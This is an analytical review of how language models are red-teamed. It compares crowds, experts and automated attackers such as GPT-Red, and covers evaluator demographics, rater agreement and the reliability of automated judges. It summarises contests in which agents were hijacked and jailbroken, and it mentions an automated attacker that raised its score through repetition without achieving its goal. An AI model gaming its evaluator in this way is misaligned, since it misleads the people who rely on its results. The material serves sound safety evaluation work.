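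Dziemian and colleagues also found no clear link between how many people attacked a model and how often the attacks succeeded. They reasonably take this as a sign that the models differed in strength. But we can learn little from it about the value of extra people, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. To measure that value, the organisers would have had to vary the number of attackers much more, for example by giving one model ten and another a thousand.

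A better measure of a crowd's work is how many different things it breaks. Kennedy and colleagues write that the main aim of red teaming is coverage, a full view of the ways a system can do harm. Contest participants broke Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios in the final results, with about 19,600 attempts. They broke Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, with about 12,000 attempts, though a larger crowd might have broken it in more.

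Coverage can also reach its limit. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the larger Gray Swan contest of spring 2025, in which every model eventually failed in every way that the organisers had specified. More participants could then find new routes to the same failures, but no new kinds of failure under the contest's rules.

### The crowd against its best members

Some of the best evidence that more evaluators find more flaws comes from a public contest that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in October 2025 in *The Attacker Moves Second*. More than 500 people attacked AI agents protected by various added defences. The researchers also attacked 29 of the same scenarios with an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly revised its own attacks based on the results.

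| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| Two other people who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

Together, the participants broke scenarios that the best all-round individual had not. Each scenario counts only once, so repeating one good attack on the same scenario can't explain this result, though it could explain a rising count of successes.

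It is harder to tell whether the crowd added a wider range of ideas or just far more attempts. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and they did not put equal effort into each, so a patient expert with a month might have broken all of them. Someone who tried only a few scenarios may also have been better than any of the three.

The comparison with the automated search has a similar weakness. Up to several hundred people attempted each scenario independently, while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Its progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so a longer run would probably not have helped much. But Nasr and colleagues think several separate runs would have helped, because results varied a lot between runs. Starting a hundred runs is also far easier for a developer than recruiting a hundred people.

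### Automated attackers

Automation is an alternative to recruiting more people, because software can supply almost unlimited effort. On Crucible, users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates are not directly comparable, since people rarely automate easy challenges. Persistence also explains some of the difference. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual sessions eight, though the researchers used the number of attempts to help decide which sessions were automated.

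Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *GPT-Red*, which describes OpenAI's newest system. It is an attacking model trained against defending models that were improving at the same time. In July 2026 they reported that it had found more successful attacks than people had in scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The trade publication IT Brief UK gave the success rates as 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for the human contestants.

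Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd had broken it. A crowd can have a low average and still break every scenario, because each scenario needs only one successful attack. The result from Wallace and colleagues shows that GPT-Red is a much better attacker than the typical contestant, but not that it would find everything the crowd found.

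Still, the gap is large, and it is in a type of security test where contests have worked well. The people's attacks also all failed when OpenAI replayed them against its later model GPT-5.6, which it had trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red itself still succeeded in just under 4% of its attempts against that model. A developer that wants to test such a model for known types of attack will probably learn more from a system like GPT-Red than from another thousand casual volunteers.

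Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that more attempts do not make up for an attacker's lack of skill, and the same is probably true of people. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, each worked through ten tasks that involved stealing data. They made similar progress on the easy tasks. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding new successes as it did more work.

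Automated attackers can also repeat themselves. In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker trained against only one defending model often settled into a narrow set of methods. Training against several models with different strengths made its methods more varied. Human evaluators also duplicate each other's work when they all go for the easiest flaw. Copies of one program, like people with the same background, are not very independent of one another.

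### What this leaves for people

In January 2026 Chouldechova and colleagues still described manual red teaming as critical for finding new kinds of attack. GPT-Red has since weakened that argument by finding at least one type of attack that was new to its developers, though other researchers found it at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the system would miss.

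People have a clearer advantage in finding new kinds of harm. OpenAI gave GPT-Red its goals, such as getting an agent to leak private data, and the system looked for ways to achieve them. Nothing directed it to look for harms that nobody had listed. Public testers can look for these if the rules let them. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper that calls for new ways of evaluating AI, argues that members of the public can reveal unintended uses and failures across languages and cultures that expert red teamers may not anticipate. The paper doesn't measure this, but the Indian participants who raised caste in Singapore's 2024 challenge are an example.

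That example also shows that finding a new kind of harm may not take many people, since those participants belonged to a group of only 54 specialists. An automated system might also suggest missing harms, but none of these studies tested that.

People are also needed where the verdict is open to dispute, because someone has to decide what counts as harmful. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red to get forbidden answers out of a model, it scored each answer by how close that answer came to the most harmful one possible, which someone had to define.

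Even where people agree about the harm, an automated attacker may learn to satisfy the scoring system instead of achieving its goal. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker raised its score through repetition without showing anything useful about the defence. They checked all their reported attacks by hand. As software produces more attacks, developers may therefore need more people to judge the results, and fewer to write attacks themselves.

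### The missing comparison

No known study has given the same system to an internal team, a group of invited experts and an open crowd and compared what they find. That would be the obvious way to settle how many testers a developer needs, and of what kind. The closest evidence is Anthropic's informal testing in 2022 and the pooled results of Nasr and colleagues, but neither compares all three groups.

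A fair comparison would have to give each team the same hours and judges, and also account for differences in access. If the internal team can read the model's private reasoning and the crowd can't, the result would reflect that access as well as the people's ability. An organiser could avoid this by giving every team the same access, but would then be testing insiders without their main advantage.

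Contest organisers could answer part of the question with records they already have. They could draw random groups of 10, 50 and 200 participants from a past contest and count how many distinct flaws each group found. If groups of 50 found nearly every flaw found in the full contest, a larger crowd added little. Organisers could then repeat the comparison with the number of attempts held constant, to separate the effect of more people from the effect of more attempts. The results would apply only to the harms the contest listed, but they would help organisers decide how many people to invite.

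## Which populations the evaluators come from

The earlier calculation for rare flaws assumes that every member of the public is equally likely to join the crowd, but in practice recruitment favours some groups. An advertisement on a labour platform reaches people who already work there, a contest at a hacking conference attracts people who enjoy hacking, and a developer that invites specialists starts with those it has heard of. Figures on who took part would show which groups were missing, but most organisers publish few or none.

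### Three populations

How well a pool of evaluators covers demographic groups depends on which population it is supposed to cover. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that summarises job applications. Its users are recruiters, but the people it may harm are applicants, many of whom will never see it. A pool that matched the country's census would include few recruiters and many people who have nothing to do with the product, and it might include nobody from an immigrant group whose foreign qualifications the chatbot undervalues.

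Comparing evaluators with the census is right if an organiser wants to know what the public as a whole would accept. To find faults in everyday use, the organiser needs evaluators who resemble the users, and to find harm to a particular group, it needs evaluators from that group. Published figures rarely allow any comparison except with the census.

### Who took part

In the table, a dash marks a detail that the organisers' main account of the exercise does not give.

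| Pool and date | People | Countries | Ethnicity | Women | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd, 2022 | 324, of whom 115 answered a survey | United States | 81.7% white, 8.7% Black, 2.6% Asian, 0.9% Hispanic | 52.2% | Nobody aged 18–24; 1.7% aged 65 or over |
| OpenAI's experts for GPT-4, 2022–23 | More than 50 | Mostly English-speaking Western countries | – | – | – |
| DEF CON, August 2023 | 2,244 | – | – | – | – |
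| *STAR*, January 2024 | 313 | United States | 55.3% white, 24.3% Black, 12.8% Hispanic, 7.3% Asian | 56.2% | 14.4% aged 18–24; 1.0% aged 65 or over |
| OpenAI's red teamers for GPT-4o, 2024 | More than 100 | Backgrounds in 29 countries | – | – | – |
| ARIA, September–October 2024 | 457 enrolled | United States | – | – | All 18 or over |
| Singapore, in person, November 2024 | 54 | Nine in Asia | – | – | – |
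| Singapore, online, December 2024 | 308 | Seven in Asia | – | – | – |
| Singapore, January 2026 | More than 80 | 14 in Asia | – | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues, published in 2026 | 20 | South Korea | – | 70% | 19–38 |

Only two of these pools come with a full breakdown, and Anthropic's covers barely a third of its crowd workers. Ganguli and colleagues say white people were slightly over-represented relative to their 75.8% share of the American population. The gap among those who answered was probably larger, because the census figure includes people who are both white and Hispanic. Anthropic's 115 respondents apparently gave one answer each, since the answers add up to 115. Just one chose Hispanic, although nearly one in five Americans is Hispanic. About two-thirds of respondents had a college degree, twice the national share.

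The 209 workers who did not answer could change these figures substantially. White people made up 29% of the crowd if none of the 209 was white, and 94% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range requires assuming that the people who answered resembled those who didn't. The makeup of the crowd also may not reflect who made most of the attacks, because about 50 workers made most of them and may have differed from the rest. Anthropic had collected the data anonymously, so the researchers could not examine whether people's backgrounds affected which attacks they made or how well these worked.

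*STAR*, a Google DeepMind project, aimed to recruit evenly across ethnic groups and genders. Participants could choose more than one ethnicity, and about a tenth gave no details. The pool was much less white than Anthropic's respondents, but women outnumbered men by almost two to one. All participants lived in the United States, for logistical reasons. *STAR* notes that very few red-teaming reports document who the raters were, and suggests that projects that did not try to recruit widely probably had even narrower pools.

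OpenAI gave no percentages for its GPT-4 experts, but it explained how its selection had skewed the group. It chose people for their research or experience in particular risks, which favoured those with advanced degrees or careers in industry. OpenAI thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they tested the model's politics and values. It also expected the group to favour risks that already worried academics and AI companies. Readers can use this explanation to judge which problems the test was most likely to miss.

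According to an announcement on Business Wire, the organisers of DEF CON made an effort to bring 220 community-college students and others from organisations that usually have little say in new technology, and more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district, who came with the group Black Tech Street. The first group made up about 10% of participants and the second about 3%. Neither the announcement nor OODA Loop's reprint of a summary of the later report describes the other participants.

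A list of countries can also make a pool look broader than it is. Six people from Japan took part in person in Singapore in 2024. They came from the University of Tokyo, Kyoto University, a national centre for language models, the government's AI safety institute and an association for deep learning (University of Tokyo, 2024). Six people from such institutions are not a cross-section of Japan, though they may have been excellent judges of Japanese stereotypes.

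### Internal red teams

Kennedy and colleagues criticize in-house red teams for lacking diversity but give no figures for any developer's team. Without such figures, outsiders can't directly measure whether crowds are more diverse than internal teams. Most of the public exercises don't give figures for their participants either.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about company teams. It is based on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, the collections of requests that developers and researchers use to test models. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. They worked in eight countries, none in Africa or Latin America. If company teams recruit from the same field, they probably share its habits of thought. But only three of the 22 worked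 in industry, and the first invitations went to the creators of the most popular datasets. According to the paper, red teaming inside companies is also often confidential, which helps explain why there is so little evidence.

The Microsoft team needs people who know other languages and cultures, which suggests that at least one large company finds its own staff too narrow for some work. But crowds can also be narrow. Everyone in Anthropic's crowd lived in one country, and a multinational company's staff could easily include more nationalities. A developer could partly show how varied its red teamers are by publishing which languages they speak and where they grew up. Ethnicity or disability would be harder to publish for a team of a dozen, because colleagues could identify individuals.

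### What rating datasets record

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for information about raters' backgrounds. They followed the citations of well-known safety datasets and searched the papers of major AI conferences for the words "culture", "dataset" and "safety", which produced 1,062 candidates. Only eight gave both demographic information about the raters, such as age and gender, and some indication of where they came from.

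The share of safety datasets that leave the information out may be lower than 99%, since a keyword search also turns up papers that contain no ratings. Still, eight is very few for a search of this size. All eight report age and gender, but only six report ethnicity, and only one, D3, asked raters about their social and economic position.

The review states that only three of the eight datasets cover more than ten countries, but its detailed table shows five that do so by at least one measure. For example, the raters for DIVE, a set of judgements about AI-generated images, were born in 50 countries but lived in only two, Britain and the United States. NLPositionality, a dataset on hate speech, covers 16 countries when counted by where raters had lived longest, but 97% of its raters belonged to a single "cultural zone", a group of countries whose people give similar answers in an international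 survey of values.

Saakyan and colleagues prefer to classify raters by country of birth or longest residence, because someone who moved recently may not yet share the values of the new country. They trust nationality less, since people with several passports may report whichever earns them the most on a labour platform. All of these are rough substitutes for culture, and no raters in the eight datasets were asked which culture they identified with. None of the datasets is balanced across culture, age, gender and ethnicity together. D3 comes closest, with age and gender balanced within each cultural zone.

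Balance matters in a diverse pool of raters because it lets researchers separate the effects of traits such as country, age and gender. If all the Indian raters in a dataset are young men and all the American raters are older women, nobody can tell which of these traits explains a difference between the two groups' ratings.

### The arithmetic of small groups

If a group makes up a share *s* of the population, the chance that a random pool of *n* people contains none of its members is

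(1 − *s*)^*n*

and the expected number of members is *n* × *s*. The table applies this to a group that is 1% of the population. The sizes are those of real pools, apart from the first, although none of those pools was a random sample.

| Size of random pool | Chance that the group is absent | Expected members |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 54 | 58% | 0.5 |
| 313 | 4% | 3 |
| 457 | 1% | 5 |
| 2,244 | Almost 0 | 22 |

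A small expert team picked without regard to background will usually have nobody from such a group. A pool of 457 will almost certainly include at least one member, which may be enough to find a flaw, but it will have far too few to estimate what the group thinks. If three of five group members in the pool call an answer harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole group who would agree runs from about 15% to 95%. Even with 22 members, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way.

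To reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points, an organiser needs about 96 members of the group. A random pool would need 9,600 people to include that many, more than four times the number who took part in the red-teaming exercise at DEF CON. Recruiting 96 people directly from the group is far cheaper.

*STAR* asked participants about religion as well as ethnicity, and its percentages work out at about five Jewish people, four Muslims and three Hindus. Any of them might have recognised an insult that other participants missed, but the groups are too small to show how American Muslims, for instance, would judge the model.

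Selecting the best performers, as the CAMLIS exercise did with ARIA's 30 highest scorers, can leave a small group with no members on the team. If five of the 457 people who enrolled belonged to a group, and scores were unrelated to background, there was a 71% chance that none of the five would be among those 30. Kennedy and colleagues describe the team as coming from a broad spectrum of backgrounds and cultures, but don't give numbers.

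### Quotas, oversampling and targeted recruitment

An organiser who uses quotas decides in advance how many people to accept from each group. This prevents the most common groups from filling all the places, if the organiser can find enough people from the others. *STAR* had fewer non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men than intended, despite efforts to recruit them.

Quotas also become unwieldy when an organiser cares about several characteristics at once. Two genders, four ethnic groups, six age bands and two categories of disability make 96 combinations, and five people in each would require a pool of 480. *STAR* directed attacks at only some combinations of gender and ethnicity to collect enough data on each. A quota controls only the characteristics it names. An organiser who fills a quota of older people from an online labour platform will get older people who are comfortable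 online, and they may overlook things that confuse older people who are not.

Oversampling means recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population would justify. The organiser can then correct for this in the overall result. Suppose 100 evaluators come from a group that is 1% of the population and 300 from the other 99%. If 80% of the group and 30% of the others call an answer harmful, the raw average is 42.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 30.5%, a fair estimate of what the whole population would say. Oversampling makes this estimate a little less precise, because it depends almost entirely on 300 people instead of 400.

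The weighted figure can mislead if the question is whether the answer harms the group. An organiser who reports only 30.5% hides the responses of the 100 group members they recruited. For that question, the organiser should report the two results separately.

Quotas and weights do little if the people an organiser wants never hear about the test. Targeted recruitment works through organisations that already know them, as DEF CON's organisers did with Black Tech Street and a network of community colleges. They also sponsored students to attend the test in Las Vegas, which matters for those who have to travel. The weakness is that the organiser depends on its partners' contacts. In Singapore, partner institutes helped to find "representative groups of domain experts", and the Japanese team shows that this can easily produce a group of academics and AI specialists.

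Open registration is the least work for an organiser. ARIA used it, as did Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, which tested image generators and let anyone volunteer. Public exercises can draw on the diversity of a whole country, as Kennedy and colleagues argue, but an enrolment rule only determines who may take part. To establish who actually did, organisers would have to survey their participants and publish the results with the response rate.

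Saakyan and colleagues warn that the more an organiser records about raters, the easier they are to identify. Anthropic's anonymous survey avoided that risk but made it impossible to match respondents to their attacks. An organiser could instead give each participant a random code that links their survey answers to their attacks without using a name, and publish results only for groups above a minimum size.

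### Languages

*STAR* tested its model only in English. Darshini Ramiah of Singapore's IMDA says in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that many safety evaluations focus on English, while people increasingly use AI in Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer and dozens of Indian languages.

Singapore's challenges cover more languages than any of the American exercises, but IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists only one regional language for each of the nine countries in the 2024 challenge. India's team worked in Hindi and Singapore's in Malay, so the exercise did not test Tamil, which many people speak in both countries. India's national AI programme was considering a similar exercise that would go beyond Hindi.

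In-person participants had to test in English too. This made it possible to compare the languages, but it probably excluded people who speak no English and so can't switch to it when a chatbot's answers in their own language are poor.

Cambodia was among the countries that joined in 2026, and IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives an example of what a Khmer speaker could add. One participant needed more than an hour to extract protected data from an application in English, but succeeded at once in Khmer. This is a single case, and if the participant tried English first, practice may explain part of the difference. Even so, evaluators who spoke no Khmer could have concluded that the application was fairly hard to break.

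### Disability, age and children

About 44% of *STAR*'s participants reported a disability, compared with 8% of those who answered Anthropic's survey, but most of the gap may come from differences in the questions. *STAR* counted anxiety and depression, which 33% and 16% of its participants reported, while Anthropic's survey listed neither. Physical disabilities allow a better comparison, and 9% of *STAR*'s participants reported difficulty with movement, compared with 3% of Anthropic's respondents. In Anthropic's survey, nobody reported difficulty hearing and only one person reported difficulty seeing.

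Who is in the pool can also affect which harms an exercise covers. In Singapore, the specialists from each country chose the three kinds of bias that concerned them most, and no country chose disability. With only three choices, they may have been more concerned about other biases. But in its summary, IMDA does not say whether any of the 54 specialists had a disability, so disabled people may not have taken part in the decision. The organisers then sorted the results into four named categories that did not include disability, which would have had to fit under "other unique challenges".

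The figures show fewer older people than disabled people. Of the 428 Anthropic respondents and *STAR* participants, about five were 65 or over. Two of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed had no raters in the oldest age group, which starts at around 55. A test with so few older evaluators is unlikely to reveal, for example, whether a chatbot talks down to older people or leaves them open to fraud.

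Children are harder to include, because an organiser can't reasonably ask a child to provoke a chatbot into abuse or sexual content. ARIA set a minimum age of 18, and the age tables for *STAR* and Anthropic's crowd also start at 18. *STAR* had about 45 people aged 18 to 24, and Anthropic's survey had none in that age group. Organisers can consult child-protection groups, as in Ofcom's example of a chatbot on a social media platform, or recruit young adults who remember being teenagers online. But ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so someone who is 24 in 2026 was about 20 then and never used it as a child.

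## How far evaluators agree and how good their work is

Even well-chosen evaluators can do poor work if they rush, misread the question or judge answers they don't understand. Researchers often look for such problems by having several people rate the same answers and measuring how far they agree.

### What kappa measures

Even people who guess will agree some of the time. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

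kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose three reviewers judge four transcripts, which get 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes for "unsafe". Each transcript has three pairs of reviewers. All three pairs agree on the first and last transcripts, but only one pair agrees on each of the others. In total, 8 of 12 pairs agree, so observed agreement is 2/3. Half of all the votes were "unsafe", so two votes picked at random would match half the time (0.5² + 0.5²). Kappa is therefore (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2), or 0.33.

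The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are of one kind. If two raters each call 90% of answers harmful, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 87%, kappa is only 0.28. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge's verdicts on chatbot counselling matched those of mental health experts 78% to 87% of the time, but a version of kappa for two raters was between 0.33 and 0.39. The paper calls this strong alignment, which overstates the agreement.

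Kappa can't show whether raters are right. Reviewers who all make the same mistake get a perfect score.

### Anthropic's reviewers

After its 2022 attack experiment, Anthropic asked three reviewers to rate the success of each attack in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, using the same 0-to-4 scale as the crowd workers who had made the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues report a kappa of 0.32 among all four ratings. Kappa rose to 0.49 when they counted only 3 and 4 as success. Excluding the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55, the highest figure they obtained. They call the agreement poor to fair.

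The first rise has to do with the scale. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4, so some of the disagreements were between people who both thought the attack had worked. A yes-or-no question removes those disagreements, though it also turns a 2 and a 3 into opposite verdicts. Raters still disagreed substantially. If they counted 35% of attacks as successes, roughly the share authors reported for their own attacks, a kappa of 0.49 means any two raters gave opposite verdicts on about 23% of transcripts.

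The second rise suggests that authors judge their own attacks differently from other people. Half of the six possible pairs among four raters include the author, so if chance agreement was similar for every pair, kappa was about 0.43 between an author and a reviewer, compared with 0.55 between two reviewers. Authors know what they were trying to achieve, and may want to believe they achieved it. But the gap may instead reflect differences between the two groups, since most authors came from Mechanical Turk, while the reviewers all came from another platform, Upwork, and were in regular contact with Anthropic's staff.

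The choice of judge also affected one of the experiment's main results. According to the automatic score, models trained with human feedback were harder to attack at larger sizes, but the attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size.

### Whether experts agree more

Judging whether these figures are due to the use of crowd workers requires a comparison with specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm.

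The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and they treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. They disagreed because they applied different standards, not because either was careless. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The researchers had deliberately chosen psychiatrists with different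 approaches, so three others might have agreed more.

Experts in chemical and biological safety agreed much more closely. For *FUSE* (2026), three of them independently scored 50 conversations for how well a model's defences held up and 50 answers for harm. Kappa was 0.71 for the conversations and 0.68 for the answers.

The highest agreement was among three researchers who labelled 1,000 answers for *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a study of programming tasks. They first discussed the labels, wrote fuller definitions and chose examples. They still disagreed on a few answers, often because someone had overlooked a brief warning in a long answer.

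*STAR* is a closer comparison with Anthropic's crowd because its raters also judged conversations in which someone had attacked a chatbot. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated the conversations in their own fields. Agreement among all the raters was 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and 0.47 when *STAR* reduced its four-point scale to yes or no. Agreement among the professionals alone may have been higher or lower.

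| Raters | What they judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reviewers | Whether an attack succeeded, yes or no | Fleiss's kappa | 0.55 |
| *STAR*'s raters | Whether the model broke a rule, yes or no | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 |
| Three programming researchers | How harmful an answer was | Kappa with partial credit for near misses | 0.91–0.95 |
| Three chemical and biological safety experts | Whether defences held and whether an answer was harmful | Kappa | 0.68–0.71 |
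| Three psychiatrists | Eight qualities of an answer | Intraclass correlation | 0.09–0.30 |

The studies use different measures, so small gaps in the table mean little. Still, the crowd reviewers rank in the middle, well above the psychiatrists. The subject and the preparation seem to matter at least as much as the raters' credentials. None of these studies had crowd workers and specialists rate the same answers, which would be the fairest way to compare them.

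### Careless and machine-made work

Low agreement is one sign of poor work, but some poor work doesn't lower agreement. Some of Anthropic's crowd workers, whose pay rewarded speed, reused one sentence many times and changed only a word or two. Ganguli and colleagues classed this as low-quality data, though reviewers might have agreed perfectly about whether each copy had worked.

A careful tester might repeat an attack and change only the name of an ethnic group, to see whether the chatbot treats one group worse than another. But a worker who wants to finish quickly has no reason to choose informative variations. Collections of attacks that researchers reuse have the same problem. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a well-known dataset labelled more than 100 harmful actions, but that most of its sentences were rewordings of the same action.

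Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Ganguli and colleagues could not rule this out for workers who asked about weapons or drugs. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with programming experience can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Few organisers seem to plan for this. Most of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reported no particular criteria for choosing raters, and none had worked with specialists outside computer science on red teaming.

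A newer problem is that crowd workers may get an AI system to do the work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two labour platforms and flagged 8% of the 50 respondents on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk as using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together or one person controlled several accounts. The samples were small and the detection method could make mistakes, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

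Anthropic's 2022 crowd did its work before ChatGPT existed. An organiser who repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk now might get mostly machine-made work.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had seen AI-generated ones. The true share may be higher, because 60% of those with more than five years' experience reported seeing them, and others may have missed them. The most common clue was an AI-like writing style, which is weak evidence about any single answer.

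Both studies concerned surveys and other written tasks, so the rate among red teamers could be different. The damage would also depend on the task. An attack that a chatbot wrote still exposes a real flaw if it works, although the organiser has paid for human variety and not received it. A rating from a chatbot is worse, because the organiser will mistake it for a person's judgement. Such ratings may also make the data look more reliable, since raters who put the same question to the same chatbot will probably agree closely.

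### Training, screening and extra raters

One remedy is to pay evaluators for their time, as *STAR* did, so that they gain nothing by rushing, though people paid by the hour can still be careless.

Training helps when raters disagree because they understand a label differently. The programming researchers' preparation probably contributed to their high agreement, although they did not measure agreement beforehand. The psychiatrists' standards still differed after 90 minutes of practice. Training can also replace raters' own ideas of harm with the organiser's.

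Screening can exclude people with a record of poor work, but it depends on that record being a reliable guide to quality. Everyone in the two-platform survey had an approval rate above 98% for earlier tasks, yet most of the Mechanical Turk respondents still appeared to use AI. Choosing a better platform made far more difference than screening by approval rate. Most of the researchers who had found AI-generated answers had expected them and taken precautions, so precautions do not keep out all such answers.

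Another common remedy is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. But on a hard question that each rater gets right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. Adding raters makes the verdict worse when most of them lack the necessary knowledge.

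Jafari and colleagues found that averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, using nine such psychiatrists would raise it above 0.75, which the researchers count as excellent. The resulting scores would be stable, but they would blend the psychiatrists' different standards into one that none of them had applied.

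*STAR* had two raters judge each conversation and explain their ratings in writing. If the ratings were at least two steps apart on the four-point scale, a third rater arbitrated, reading the conversation and both explanations before giving a rating and reasons. *STAR* kept all three ratings. The arbitrators usually weighed both arguments rather than simply picking a side, which is more informative than a vote.

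However, the rule for calling an arbitrator misses some disagreements about the verdict. If one evaluator thinks a rule was probably broken and another thinks it probably wasn't, their ratings are only one step apart, so the dispute doesn't reach an arbitrator. Arbitration is also hard to use on hundreds of thousands of attempts, because two written explanations and a third reader take time.

Organisers can remove duplicates with less effort, but deleting only exact copies, as in the Gray Swan contest on hijacked agents, leaves reworded ones in the count. A program that also deleted near-copies would catch more of these, but it might also delete useful tests, such as one of two requests that differ only in the ethnic group they mention.

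### Automated judges

Large exercises can produce more material than people can check. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about a competition with more than two million chats, far too many to hire people to read. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human annotation, while 35 used language models as judges and 39 used classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories (some papers used more than one method). Twenty-three of the 76 papers did not define harm.

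The researchers ran eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models to see how much the choice of judge matters. One researcher also labelled every answer under a written guideline and counted 48 successful attacks. The table gives the errors of four judges, measured against those labels.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Failures counted as successes, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|
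| Search for phrases of refusal | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3, from Meta | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only 2% of the failed attacks as successful. But because far more attacks failed than succeeded, these errors made up 20 of the 65 attacks it flagged (31%). When a model resists most attacks, even a low error rate can badly inflate the measured success rate.

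Some of the mistakes were clear. OpenAI Moderation is given only the answer, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Other mistakes depended on what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as a parody. One person assigned the human labels, so another person might have labelled some answers differently.

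In this test, the choice of judge changed which model looked safer. OpenAI Moderation counted more than twice as many successes against Llama 3 as against Llama 2. The HarmBench classifier counted more against Llama 2, though that difference could be due to chance. The human labels showed almost no difference between the two models. The best of the eight judges, a language model given written criteria and a yes-or-no question, reached a kappa of 0.81 with the human labels. That is higher than the agreement among the chemical and biological safety experts, although the tasks were different.

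Other tests also show that a judge can look accurate overall and still be unreliable at the important task of identifying successful jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges. The best one, which divides each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, judged 92% of 400 answers correctly. On a harder set of answers with no refusals, a judge that gives a single overall verdict was right 86% of the time, but 35% of the successful jailbreaks it reported were false.

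Compared with 600 human labels, the judging system in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. It missed a third of successful attacks in biology, where missing one could be especially serious.

Language models that judge mental health responses also vary in how closely they agree with humans. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgements of answers to people showing signs of psychosis with a human consensus. Overall kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. An organiser may therefore be able to trust a judge on one criterion but not on another.

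Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest let participants appeal the automated judge's decisions to human experts. This uses the experts' scarce time on cases where participants think the judge was wrong. But people competing for prizes have a strong reason to appeal when their attacks are rejected and none when they are wrongly accepted, so appeals will tend to correct missed successes and leave false successes in the count. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organisers later applied a stricter AI judge before turning the successful attacks into a permanent test.

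The later contest on hijacked agents relied less on AI judgement, since an ordinary program checked for the forbidden action in 39 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues used an AI judge in 34 scenarios to score concealment from 0 to 10, and an attempt had to score above 7 to count as a success. The organisers based that threshold on their experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. A different threshold might have changed the number of successes.

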